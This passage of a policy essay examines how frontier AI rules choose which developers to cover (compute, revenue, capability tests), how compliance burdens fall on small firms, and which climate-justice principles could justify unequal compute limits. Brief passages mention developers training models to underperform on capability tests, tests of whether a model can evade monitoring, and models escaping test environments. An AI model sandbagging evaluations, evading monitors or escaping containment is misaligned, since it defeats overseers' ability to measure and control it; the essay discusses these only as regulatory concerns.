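| Only models at least nine months old for AI research | No limit on compute | Leader | Helps trailing developers if they can rent the leader's older models |

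## Deciding which developers are covered

Whoever writes a limit must first say which developers it covers, and this choice can matter more than the limit itself. If a 15% share cap covers only those of the four invented developers with more than 200 units of total compute, the open-weight lab keeps all 90 of its units of capability research and overtakes the challenger, which is left with 60.

Lawmakers can decide which developers to cover based on training compute, revenue, research spending, measured capability, or a judgement of the company as a whole. Each is a proxy for how dangerous a developer's work is and how easily the developer can pay for precautions, both of which are harder to observe. Danger and ability to pay often don't go together, since a small firm can have a dangerous model and a rich firm can spend heavily on AI that threatens nobody.

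### Thresholds in law and in Congress

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher and adds a test of developer size. Developers that meet both tests must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Those that meet only the compute test have lighter reporting duties, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two tests, after amendments replaced an earlier test based on $100 million in compute spending. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating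 the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's frontier law with these two because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and pass one of two financial tests.

| Rule | Status | Training compute | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10^25 FLOP | None |
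| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the full duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the full duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal, June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
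| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million training cost |

Three AI bills are before Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. So a developer below a federal threshold could still be covered by California's law.

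The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would base duties on what a system can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies that train frontier models would publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, while companies that only use other people's AI tools would have the lightest requirements. The bill grew out of a longer draft in which only companies with gross revenue above $50 million could count as frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, so a low-revenue lab with a huge model would have had some duties in California but none under the draft. Transformer notes that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

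Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is a form of licensing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

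These three approaches burden small firms differently. Reports and audits cost roughly the same for every developer. Waiting for approval hurts most when a company has one product and little cash. Liability seems fairer because it grows with the harm done, but a small firm may be unable to insure against a very large claim.

### Training compute

A compute test helps developers because it lets them work out before training whether the rule will apply to them. They can also easily estimate the cost. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second assumed earlier, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per hour, that costs $17 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. A well-funded start-up or a national university programme can therefore afford a training run that reaches the European threshold, while reaching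 the Californian one still requires substantial capital.

More developers cross a fixed compute threshold each year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both are 90% intervals). The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Scarcity has recently raised rental prices, which slows start-ups that rent chips but does not stop the companies that are buying them.

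The 10^26 FLOP threshold also misses some of the best models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The models below the threshold include some that advanced the frontier, according to a statement quoted in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and the figures include the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. One commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the threshold.

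If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the compute threshold is enough. But the Act's duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model, and a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP isn't one, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less forthcoming company would not have to publish one for a model like this.

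Efficiency also affects which rivals bear the rule's burden. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the other, using worse methods, with 2 × 10^26. Only the second has to comply. Since leaders often have better methods, a compute threshold can cover a trailing developer but exempt a leader whose model is just as dangerous.

Anthropic recommends lowering the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes its training is more efficient. This is plausible, but he is guessing, because he can't see rivals' figures. The lower threshold would cover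 the Claude models that the current one misses, but it would also cover every developer between the two thresholds unless some other test excused them.

### Revenue and research spending

Developers are usually exempted because they have too little revenue. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A revenue test is a reasonable way to identify firms that can afford a compliance department, but it poorly predicts whether their models are dangerous.

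A revenue test can exempt a leading developer, as Anthropic's history shows. By Amodei's account, its revenue had reached only about $100 million a year by the end of 2023. A few months later it released Claude 3 Opus, then one of the best models in the world. SB 53's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it would have exempted Anthropic from the heaviest duties throughout 2024.

A revenue test would exempt some well-funded labs. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, without selling anything. The test would also tend to exempt open-weight labs, which earn little from each user, and state-backed labs that don't need customers.

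A test based on gross revenue covers companies whose income has nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI. This is better in principle, but that revenue is hard to measure at a company like Google, where AI improves search results and the income comes from advertisements.

A research spending test covers labs that have no revenue yet, which is presumably why Anthropic's framework offers it as an alternative. A lab that spends more than $1 billion a year on research has to comply even if it earns nothing. On its own, though, the test would also cover a carmaker that spends that much on self-driving software, so it needs to be paired with a compute or capability test. It can also miss labs that build capable models cheaply. The Chinese lab DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in late 2024, at under $6 million.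 That figure excluded salaries and earlier experiments, and whether a firm exceeds the threshold could depend on how much of that spending a regulator counts.

As computing gets cheaper, a compute test covers more developers because more of them can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but a cost test of $100 million excludes more runs of that size. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it met both thresholds, and would have raised its dollar figures with inflation each year, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Had it become law, more large runs would gradually have fallen below the cost threshold. That would have reduced the burden on small developers, but it would also have exempted models that were no safer for having cost less to train.

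### Measured capability and the company as a whole

Measuring what a model can do comes closest to the actual concern, but it is hard to do with one number. OpenAI's perplexity proposal uses pretraining loss, which Kaplan compares with Anthropic's internal capability index in figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the index, while the later o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted the more capable o3. Kaplan therefore prefers combining measures, including benchmarks run after all training is finished and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

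Unlike compute tests, such tests treat efficient and wasteful developers alike. Their main drawback is that a start-up knows how much compute it plans to use but not how its model will score, so it may learn only after spending its investors' money that it needs a licence. A developer can also influence the result by training its model to do badly on the relevant tests, or by putting little effort into finding out what the model can do. Small developers have the extra excuse that thorough testing is expensive.

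Trailing developers would reach a fixed capability threshold soon after the leaders. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model matched the cyber abilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If a rule imposed duties at a certain level of hacking skill, the leaders would bear them alone for about half a year. The findings in SB 53 likewise state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

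In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan also argued for regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, instead of regulating individual models. Many dangers arise inside a company before any release, such as when an unfinished model escapes its test environment or when automated research speeds up. Secrets about training methods also belong to the company, not to any one model. Under this approach, Anthropic's models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would raise no difficulty, because the rules would cover everything the company did.

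The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of size: a valuation over $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in annual AI research spending, more than $500 million in AI revenue, training above 10^26 FLOP and more than 500 AI staff. It has a separate requirement about frontier capability. The valuation and fundraising measures would each cover Safe Superintelligence. They also depend on investor sentiment, so a firm could become covered because of a good funding round and stop being covered after a market crash, with no change in its models.

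### Staying just below the line

Any sharp threshold gives firms near it a reason to stay below it. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year and is required once a firm's revenue reaches $500 million. A firm that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need another $100 million in sales to pay for it. Between $500 million and $600 million, the firm is therefore worse off than it was just below the threshold, and its managers may delay a product launch or push income into the next year.

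There is evidence of this behaviour in France, where many labour-law duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*.

A compute threshold is even easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can stop at 9.9 × 10^25, which is only 10% less, and may make up the difference by training on better data. Companies could also split a project between affiliates or build up a model through several rounds of fine-tuning. SB 53 prevents both by adding up affiliates' revenue and counting fine-tuning towards the compute total. It can't do much about a developer that just becomes more efficient. This is partly welcome, because efficient training saves energy and money, but it leaves the public with a capable model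 and no report on its risks.

### Why compliance weighs more on small firms

Much compliance work doesn't grow with the number of customers. A company writes one safety framework, runs one set of dangerous-capability tests per model and maintains one security programme. If this costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.03% of a $60 billion annual revenue, 0.4% of $5 billion and 10% of $200 million. For the smallest of these companies, that could easily turn a profit into a loss.

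The $20 million is an assumption, and real estimates for frontier rules are scarce. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI products would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Auditing a frontier model takes far more work than auditing such products, which include hiring software. Anthropic's contract with Accenture comes to $200 million a year, but that is what a very rich company chose to spend, so it is weak evidence of the minimum a regulator would accept. The likely range is therefore wide. At $2 million a year, the firm with $200 million in revenue would lose 1% of its revenue and could absorb the loss, while at $50 million it would lose a quarter and probably close.

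Licensing also delays developers, a burden that fee schedules don't include. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months spends a sixth of that time waiting if approval takes three months. A large company in the same queue keeps selling its existing models. The length of the queue depends on the government's resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that, under one proposal for assessment before release, the federal testing centre, CAISI, would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

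Flat penalties are also regressive. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act set a fine of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is 0.5% of revenue for the firm with $200 million, but about 0.002% for the firm with $60 billion. The EU AI Act is better because it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the maximum is €15 million where that is higher, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined 7.5% of it.

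### Evidence from privacy law

The best measurements of how a costly technology rule affects small firms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for work such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' vendor use fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and relative concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

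The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, although they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had examined most closely. People who cite the 17% figure as proof that regulation entrenches big technology companies usually leave this out.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found a larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that about a third of the available apps left the store because of the law, and the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model implies that consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. They mainly compare the store before and after the law, so other changes at the store in 2018 may explain part of the fall.

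Neither number applies directly to frontier AI. The GDPR reached almost anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including hobbyists with a free app who could avoid all the costs by withdrawing it. Frontier rules apply to a few dozen developers at most, and a company that has spent $170 million on one training run won't abandon the model over a $20 million bill. The app study is better evidence of what would happen if a legislature imposed audits on every AI developer regardless of size.

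The vendor study applies better to AI, because customers' choices drove the change. Websites seem to have judged that a big vendor was the safer partner under a new law. Banks and hospitals might reason the same way about AI and buy only from developers that hold a licence or have passed an audit. A start-up exempt from the rule would then lose these customers, even though it saved the cost of an audit. Letting exempt developers volunteer for a subsidised audit would help.

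### The charge that licensing protects incumbents

Economists have long suspected that established firms can profit from their own regulation. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, for instance by controlling entry. A company can gain from a rule even after paying to comply with it. For example, if a rule costs the market leader $20 million but keeps out a rival that would have taken 1% of its $60 billion in sales, it protects $600 million of the leader's revenue.

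David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. In August 2026 he called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In October he wrote that a bill circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

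Supporters of such rules reply that the thresholds exist to spare start-ups. Anthropic said the requirements in its earlier transparency proposal should apply only to established developers of the most capable models, so as not to burden smaller ones. In July 2025 it proposed a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). Its June 2026 framework raised the revenue threshold fivefold but set a compute threshold one-tenth of California's.

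The reply works well for ordinary start-ups. Under the June framework, a company with $100 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending has no duties even if it trains above 10^25 FLOP. If the bill that Sacks attacked keeps the revenue and spending tests, most of Silicon Valley would stay outside it for a long time. But his word "eventually" is partly justified, because the framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation and AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. A successful company that sells software built on other people's models could pass $500 million in revenue, decide to train its own model, and become subject to rules designed for Anthropic.

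Thresholds don't help a challenger that has already crossed them. If compliance costs the assumed $20 million a year, a challenger with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, 12 times the leader's share. That is unlikely to decide whether it catches up, since a single training run can cost several times as much, and compute and talent are much higher barriers to entry than compliance. The objection to licensing is therefore strongest where approval is slow or unpredictable, because investors can't budget for a refusal the way they can for an audit.

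This argument is also stronger against rules without a size test. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators took "all" literally, they would extend fixed costs to the start-ups that SB 53 exempts, and the app study would be more relevant.

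### Remedies

Phasing duties in is a fairly simple solution to the problem of the sharp line. Suppose the $20 million cost of the duties began at zero for a firm with $500 million in revenue and rose evenly to the full amount at $1 billion. Each extra $25 million of sales would then add $1 million in compliance costs. A firm with a 20% margin would earn $5 million on those sales, so growth would always increase its profit. Real duties can't be increased this smoothly, but a regulator can add them in stages: first a published self-assessment, then an outside review, then evaluators inside the company. SB 53 and the AI Act already have two levels each.

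Some duties should be the same for developers of every size, though. If a start-up's model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public needs the same safeguards as it would if the model were Google's. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A model's measured capability should determine what its developer may do, and the developer's revenue should determine how much of the checking it pays for.

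Fees in proportion to revenue would achieve the second part. Under equal fees, three firms with revenues of $60 billion, $5 billion and $200 million might each pay $20 million. If they split the same $60 million total by revenue, each would pay 0.09% of its revenue, which comes to $55.2 million, $4.6 million and about $184,000. The largest firm would object that it was paying for inspections of its competitors, but it would also benefit if the inspections prevented an accident that would bring stricter rules for everyone. Fees can share only the external costs, since each firm still has to pay its own staff to prepare for the inspectors. Anthropic's framework would also scale penalties to revenue.

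California's advisers suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the proceeds going to a public computing cluster, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would help those who use the cluster but do nothing for a small firm that has to buy an audit. If an audit costs every firm about the same, so does the surcharge, which would then take the largest share of revenue from the smallest firms. A levy on revenue would raise the money more fairly.

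Sharing audits would reduce their total cost. Anthropic proposes funding them through the government or a common industry fund, with highly rated evaluators assigned at random in high-stakes cases. The main purpose is to keep evaluators independent, but pooled funding would also spare small developers from finding and hiring their own. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. Regulators could also accept one another's audits, so that a developer doesn't pay separately in the EU, California and New York. They could let a firm that adapts an open-weight model reuse the original developer's tests for whatever it hasn't changed.

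Finally, someone needs the power to change the definition of a covered developer. SB 53's drafters took that power away from the attorney general and substituted an annual report that recommends changes to the legislature. This protects developers from surprises, but the 10^26 figure will stand until legislators vote to change it, regardless of what Kaplan discloses. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the threshold itself.

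A compute threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. Small developers would gain most, because they would stay exempt as long as their training runs stayed well below the largest. But a model that could help an attacker disable a power grid is no less dangerous once someone else has trained one with ten times the compute. A moving compute threshold therefore suits reporting duties and audit fees, but the conditions on dangerous models need a fixed threshold based on capability.

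## Choosing a principle that can justify unequal burdens

A developer that loses more than its rivals under a rule will want to know why it should, and showing that the rule works does not answer that question. The designer needs a principle, meaning a general reason for dividing the burden in a particular way, and that reason must still hold if the parties change places. Philosophers have worked out the main candidate principles for the case of climate change, where countries with very different incomes and past emissions have to share the cost of emitting less.

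Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), assumed that some goods may be distributed unequally but dignity and respect may not. On this view, a division is fair if a person could accept it without becoming somebody else's servant. He defended three principles that he thought people everywhere would recognise: those who caused a problem should bear extra burdens, those who have most should normally contribute most, and nobody should have to give up an adequate minimum.

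To see what each principle implies for AI, suppose a government limits the four invented developers to a total of 250 units of capability research a year, down from the 1,000 they use now.

### Grandfathering

Grandfathering would leave every developer with a quarter of the research compute it uses now. Real emissions schemes usually contain some grandfathering, but most philosophers dismiss it as unjust. In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Bovens (2011) set out to defend it using John Locke's theory of property.

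On Locke's account, a settler may fence off common land if he leaves "enough and as good" for others and takes no more than he can use. Some settlers take larger plots than others. When further fencing would harm somebody, the community closes the commons but lets people keep what they have. Bovens argues that early industry used the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases in much the same way, and that those who invested while this did no harm acquired a claim that later arrivals can't cancel by demanding equal shares. When fish run short in a lake, he points out, we at least partly respect the investments people have already made in boats, instead of giving everybody in the neighbourhood the same quota.

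The leader can argue along the same lines. It bought its chips and hired its researchers when no limit existed. It paid for the chips, so the common resource it used is the amount of danger that society will tolerate. But its claim covers only what it built before that tolerance ran out. Bovens holds that use beyond that point creates no claim, even if the user could not have known. That point is hard to date, but chips ordered after September 2026, when the heads of the biggest labs called for a slower pace, surely support a weaker claim than chips bought in 2022.

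Even early claims can lapse. Bovens uses Robert Nozick's example of a desert where every well dries up except one. The owner may not charge whatever he likes for the water if his well survived by luck, but perhaps may if it survived because he looked after it. Bovens concludes that ownership gives way when it seriously harms others and the owner can't point to good stewardship. Permanent emission quotas would keep poor countries poor, so he wants quotas to converge towards equality over time. Permanent boat licences on a lake seem fine to him, because people who miss out can find another lake or another hobby. A challenger shut out of frontier research falls between these two cases, because it loses its main business but its engineers and investors can go elsewhere.

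In *What is grandfathering?*, Knight (2012) objects that first-come rights appeal to us only because everyone seems to have had the same chance to claim them. Later generations never had that chance, and what they get depends on what they happen to inherit. Hayward, in *Climate Change and Ethics*, reports the related worry that grandfathering would lock less developed countries into underdevelopment. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) also rejects the Lockean argument but offers a different defence. Bovens answers that past use is only one consideration among several, and that its weight fades.

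Knight's defence does not appeal to property rights. He distinguishes a strong version, in which only past emissions count, a moderate one, in which they always count for something, and a weak one, in which they only break ties. He defends the moderate version because high emitters have come to rely on their emissions. Suppose one person emits 6 tonnes and another 3, they are equally well off, and their total must fall to 5. Once each has 2 tonnes, the fifth does more good if it goes to the high emitter, who would otherwise have to cut by two thirds, while the low emitter would have to cut by only one third.

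This argument gives an AI leader only limited support for a larger allowance. If every doubling of research compute yields the same amount of progress, an extra unit advances any two developers with the same allowance equally, whatever they used before. The leader's progress reaches more people, since the leader uses 40 times as much compute to serve customers as the open-weight lab does. That is some reason to give the leader more, but progress at the frontier also brings the newest dangers.

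### Equal allowances

Equal division gives the consortium more than it can use. If the regulator shares out the surplus, the consortium keeps 10 units and the other three get 80 each. The principle's appeal comes from climate policy, where nobody owns the atmosphere and each person seems to have an equal claim to it.

Companies are not persons, though, and equality between them is easy to abuse because a firm could double its allowance by splitting in two. Counting people instead nearly reverses the result. If we use compute that serves customers as a rough measure of users, equal shares per user would give the leader 196 units, the challenger 49, the open-weight lab 5 and the consortium none. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) rejects equal emission quotas even for persons, arguing that recent heavy emitters should get less and that poor people have a stronger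 claim.

A better argument for equal allowances per company is that they can keep competition open. A sports league may limit every club to the same wage bill for this reason, without supposing that clubs have equal moral worth. An absolute cap can do the same for developers, but the justification is then that customers and the public benefit from having several strong competitors.

### Contribution to the risk

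Shue begins with the rule parents teach their children that they should clean up their own mess. Someone who makes a mess for his own benefit and leaves others to deal with it has treated them as servants. The victims may therefore demand that he bear extra burdens at least as large as the advantage he took.

Rich countries reply that they didn't know that burning coal would warm the planet. Shue answers that they can fairly be held responsible for the damage, though not punished for it. Caney thinks this goes too far, and would hold those who were excusably ignorant liable only up to the amount they gained. AI developers can hardly claim ignorance, since the heads of leading labs have described the dangers publicly and at length.

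The harder problem is how to measure a contribution. If capability research is the measure and the developers share the 750-unit cut in proportion to it, the leader gives up 450 units, the challenger 225, the open-weight lab 67.5 and the consortium 7.5. Each then keeps exactly what grandfathering would have given it. The principle puts an extra burden on the leader only if some research counts as harmless, or if past research counts against those who did it. *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* (Page, 2011) discusses a climate proposal from Oxfam that would let every state emit 2 tonnes per person without penalty. If each developer's first 50 units of research are likewise exempt, and the developers share the cut in proportion to what they use above that, the leader keeps 109 units, the challenger 77, the open-weight lab 54 and the consortium all 10.

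Compute is a crude measure of danger, and regulators will argue for years about a better one. Caney replies to the same complaint about climate that uncertainty calls for care in applying a principle but doesn't show that the principle is wrong. Anyone who wants to prevent a harm has to know what causes it, whichever principle they use to share the burdens.

### Ability to pay

Shue explains the appeal of this principle with an example of three people whose yearly incomes are $9,000, $3,000 and $900, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each contributes a third, the richest pays ten times as much as the poorest, which may seem more than fair. But the poorest is left with $600 and starves. Flat rates look fair because we focus on what people pay and forget what they have left. A 15% share cap has the same defect, since it leaves the consortium with 1.5 units, which may be too little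 to do useful work on a modern model.

A rich developer may object that the problem isn't its fault. Caney replies that someone blameless will bear the burden whatever happens, whether the rich, the poor or the victims of inaction, and that the rich have the least cause for complaint. Another objection is that firms will invest less if success brings larger burdens. Shue accepts that people need some incentive but denies that they need an unlimited one. For frontier AI, the rule is partly meant to somewhat weaken the incentive to race.

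Ability to pay gives a strange result when applied to compute itself. If customer compute stands in for income, the leader has 78% of the total. Sharing the cut on that basis would leave the leader with 12 units and the challenger with 153. The government would have made the challenger the new frontier developer, although nothing suggests that the challenger is safer. The principle is much better suited to sharing money costs. Of a $510 million bill for audits and safety research, the leader would pay $400 million, the challenger $100 million, the open-weight lab $10 million and the consortium nothing.

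### Benefit received

The ability-to-pay principle gives no reason for the rich to owe anything other than that they can afford it. Page suggests that they owe something because they gained from the activities that caused the harm, even if others carried out those activities. He compares them to people who receive the interest on stolen property. Their duty ends when they have repaired the injustice or used up the benefit.

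For AI, this principle assigns burdens to companies that the other principles leave out. Chip makers and cloud providers have earned enormous sums from the race without training a frontier model. An open-weight lab that learned from a leader's outputs also gained from risks it didn't take. The leaders would still bear the largest burden, because most of the gain from frontier research goes to them.

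Page concedes that nobody can cleanly separate wealth produced by emissions from wealth that would have existed anyway. He would therefore use benefit only to adjust shares set on other grounds. In AI, a developer's gain from the rule itself is easier to measure. If a share cap frees 450 of the leader's units and the leader sells them to customers, its accounts will show the extra income.

### Priority for the worst off

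Shue's third principle applies when some people lack enough for a decent life although there is more than enough for everyone. An agreement may then ask those people to cooperate but not to sacrifice anything, and the better-off must help them reach that level. Critics say that people owe this only to fellow citizens. Shue replies that if the rich have no duty towards poor foreigners, poor foreigners have no duty to help the rich with their environmental problems.

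The principle protects people, such as patients at a clinic that relies on a free model because it can't afford a paid one. It may also protect people who would suffer most in a disaster and can do least to prepare for it, which would be a reason for stricter limits on everyone. It can't protect a small developer merely because it is small, since a company doesn't need food or shelter. But where poor users depend on small developers, a government could guarantee each developer up to 50 units and divide the rest by past use. The consortium would keep its 10, the open-weight lab would get 50, the challenger 63 and the leader 127.

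### Where the principles agree

This table shows how each principle would divide the 250 units, in the order leader, challenger, open-weight lab and consortium.

| Principle | Measure | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Past research | 150 / 75 / 22.5 / 2.5 |
| Equality between companies | Equal shares, with unused units passed on | 80 / 80 / 80 / 10 |
| Equality between users | Customer compute | 196 / 49 / 5 / 0 |
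| Contribution to the risk | Research above 50 units | 109 / 77 / 54 / 10 |
| Ability to pay | Customer compute, as a stand-in for income | 12 / 153 / 75 / 10 |
| Priority for the worst off | A floor of 50 units, then past research | 127 / 63 / 50 / 10 |

Contribution and ability to pay both place the main burden on the leader and none on the consortium, and benefit received supports the same division. Shue found similar agreement on climate, where his three principles all assign the initial costs to the wealthy industrialised states. A designer can therefore defend placing most of the burden on the leader without settling which principle is correct. Grandfathering is the main exception because it preserves the leader's advantage.

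But the principles give different results for the challenger, which does a lot of risky research but has little income. It loses 74% of its research under the contribution principle and only 49% under ability to pay. Page noticed that the principles also diverge when applied to countries, and proposed using them in stages. Ability to pay would first excuse those too poor to bear a share of the burden, contribution would then set everyone else's shares, and benefit would adjust them. Caney also combines contribution with ability to pay, but Page complains that Caney never explains why contribution should come first.

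There is a fairly good reason to divide compute mainly by how much danger each developer creates. The limits exist to reduce that danger, so they should be tightest for the developers who create the most. Evaluators and safety research only need money, so ability to pay should decide who funds them. A challenger that builds dangerous systems but has little money would then face strict limits and pay a small share of these costs.

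### What does not carry over from climate

Shue bases his argument from contribution on an advantage already taken. He distinguishes it from the weaker polluter pays principle, which only requires polluters to cover the cost of pollution from now on. AI developers mostly fall under the weaker principle, because most of the damage that people fear from AI has not happened. They owe precautions in proportion to the risks they are creating, and compensation for the accidents they have already caused, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

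Climate change is also the sum of many emissions, none of which would matter much alone. Greenhouse gases mix, so nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular country. An AI catastrophe might come from one developer, and investigators might well be able to identify it. That makes liability more practical than it is for climate change, but exemptions more dangerous. If an exempt developer trains a model that escapes, everybody else's restraint may have achieved nothing, whereas a poor country that keeps its modest emissions warms the world only slightly more.

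A trailing developer may also pose more risk per unit of compute. It may have fewer safety staff, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In the example, the open-weight lab would contribute as much risk as the leader if each unit of its compute were 6.7 times as dangerous as the leader's. But a lab six months behind mostly repeats what the leader has done, and defenders have had those six months to study such models and fix the weaknesses they expose. The leader, by contrast, creates dangers that nobody has met before. Small size is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a regulator should look at the lab's safeguards and release plans before deciding its share of the burden.

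### Whether companies have claims of their own

The parties to a climate treaty are governments that represent their people, but many of the parties to an AI rule are companies, and it isn't obvious that a company can be treated unfairly at all. Knight takes individuals to be the ultimate moral unit, so a country's emission rights matter only because they serve its people. Companies cannot suffer, so their rights must also matter only because they serve people.

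Companies can still have duties. Caney argues that the duty to pay falls on any body that can possess wealth, including corporations. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit similarly hold that an organisation can make decisions and answer for them, but that its rights should depend on the interests of individuals. A company can therefore have a duty to show restraint even if it has no basic claim to survive.

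When a developer complains of unfairness, the regulator should ask which people would be worse off. The answer might include several groups with claims of different strength:

- Workers may lose their jobs and have to move. AI researchers will probably find new ones quickly, but support staff and people in towns that depend on a data centre may not.
- Users lose a product or pay more for it. This is serious where the developer serves people whom others neglect, for example speakers of a small language.
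- Investors have a weaker claim, since they knew that governments might regulate AI and could spread their money over many companies. It becomes stronger if a government encouraged them to invest and then changed the rules.
- Citizens have an interest in not depending on one or two suppliers, and in research that no company controls. Citizens of other countries may have further claims, which their governments press.

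This approach changes how much weight the four developers' losses deserve. The consortium has no shareholders, but students and independent researchers depend on it, and the public relies on them to check what companies say. A challenger may lose billions of dollars, with most of the loss falling on investors who knowingly took the risk.

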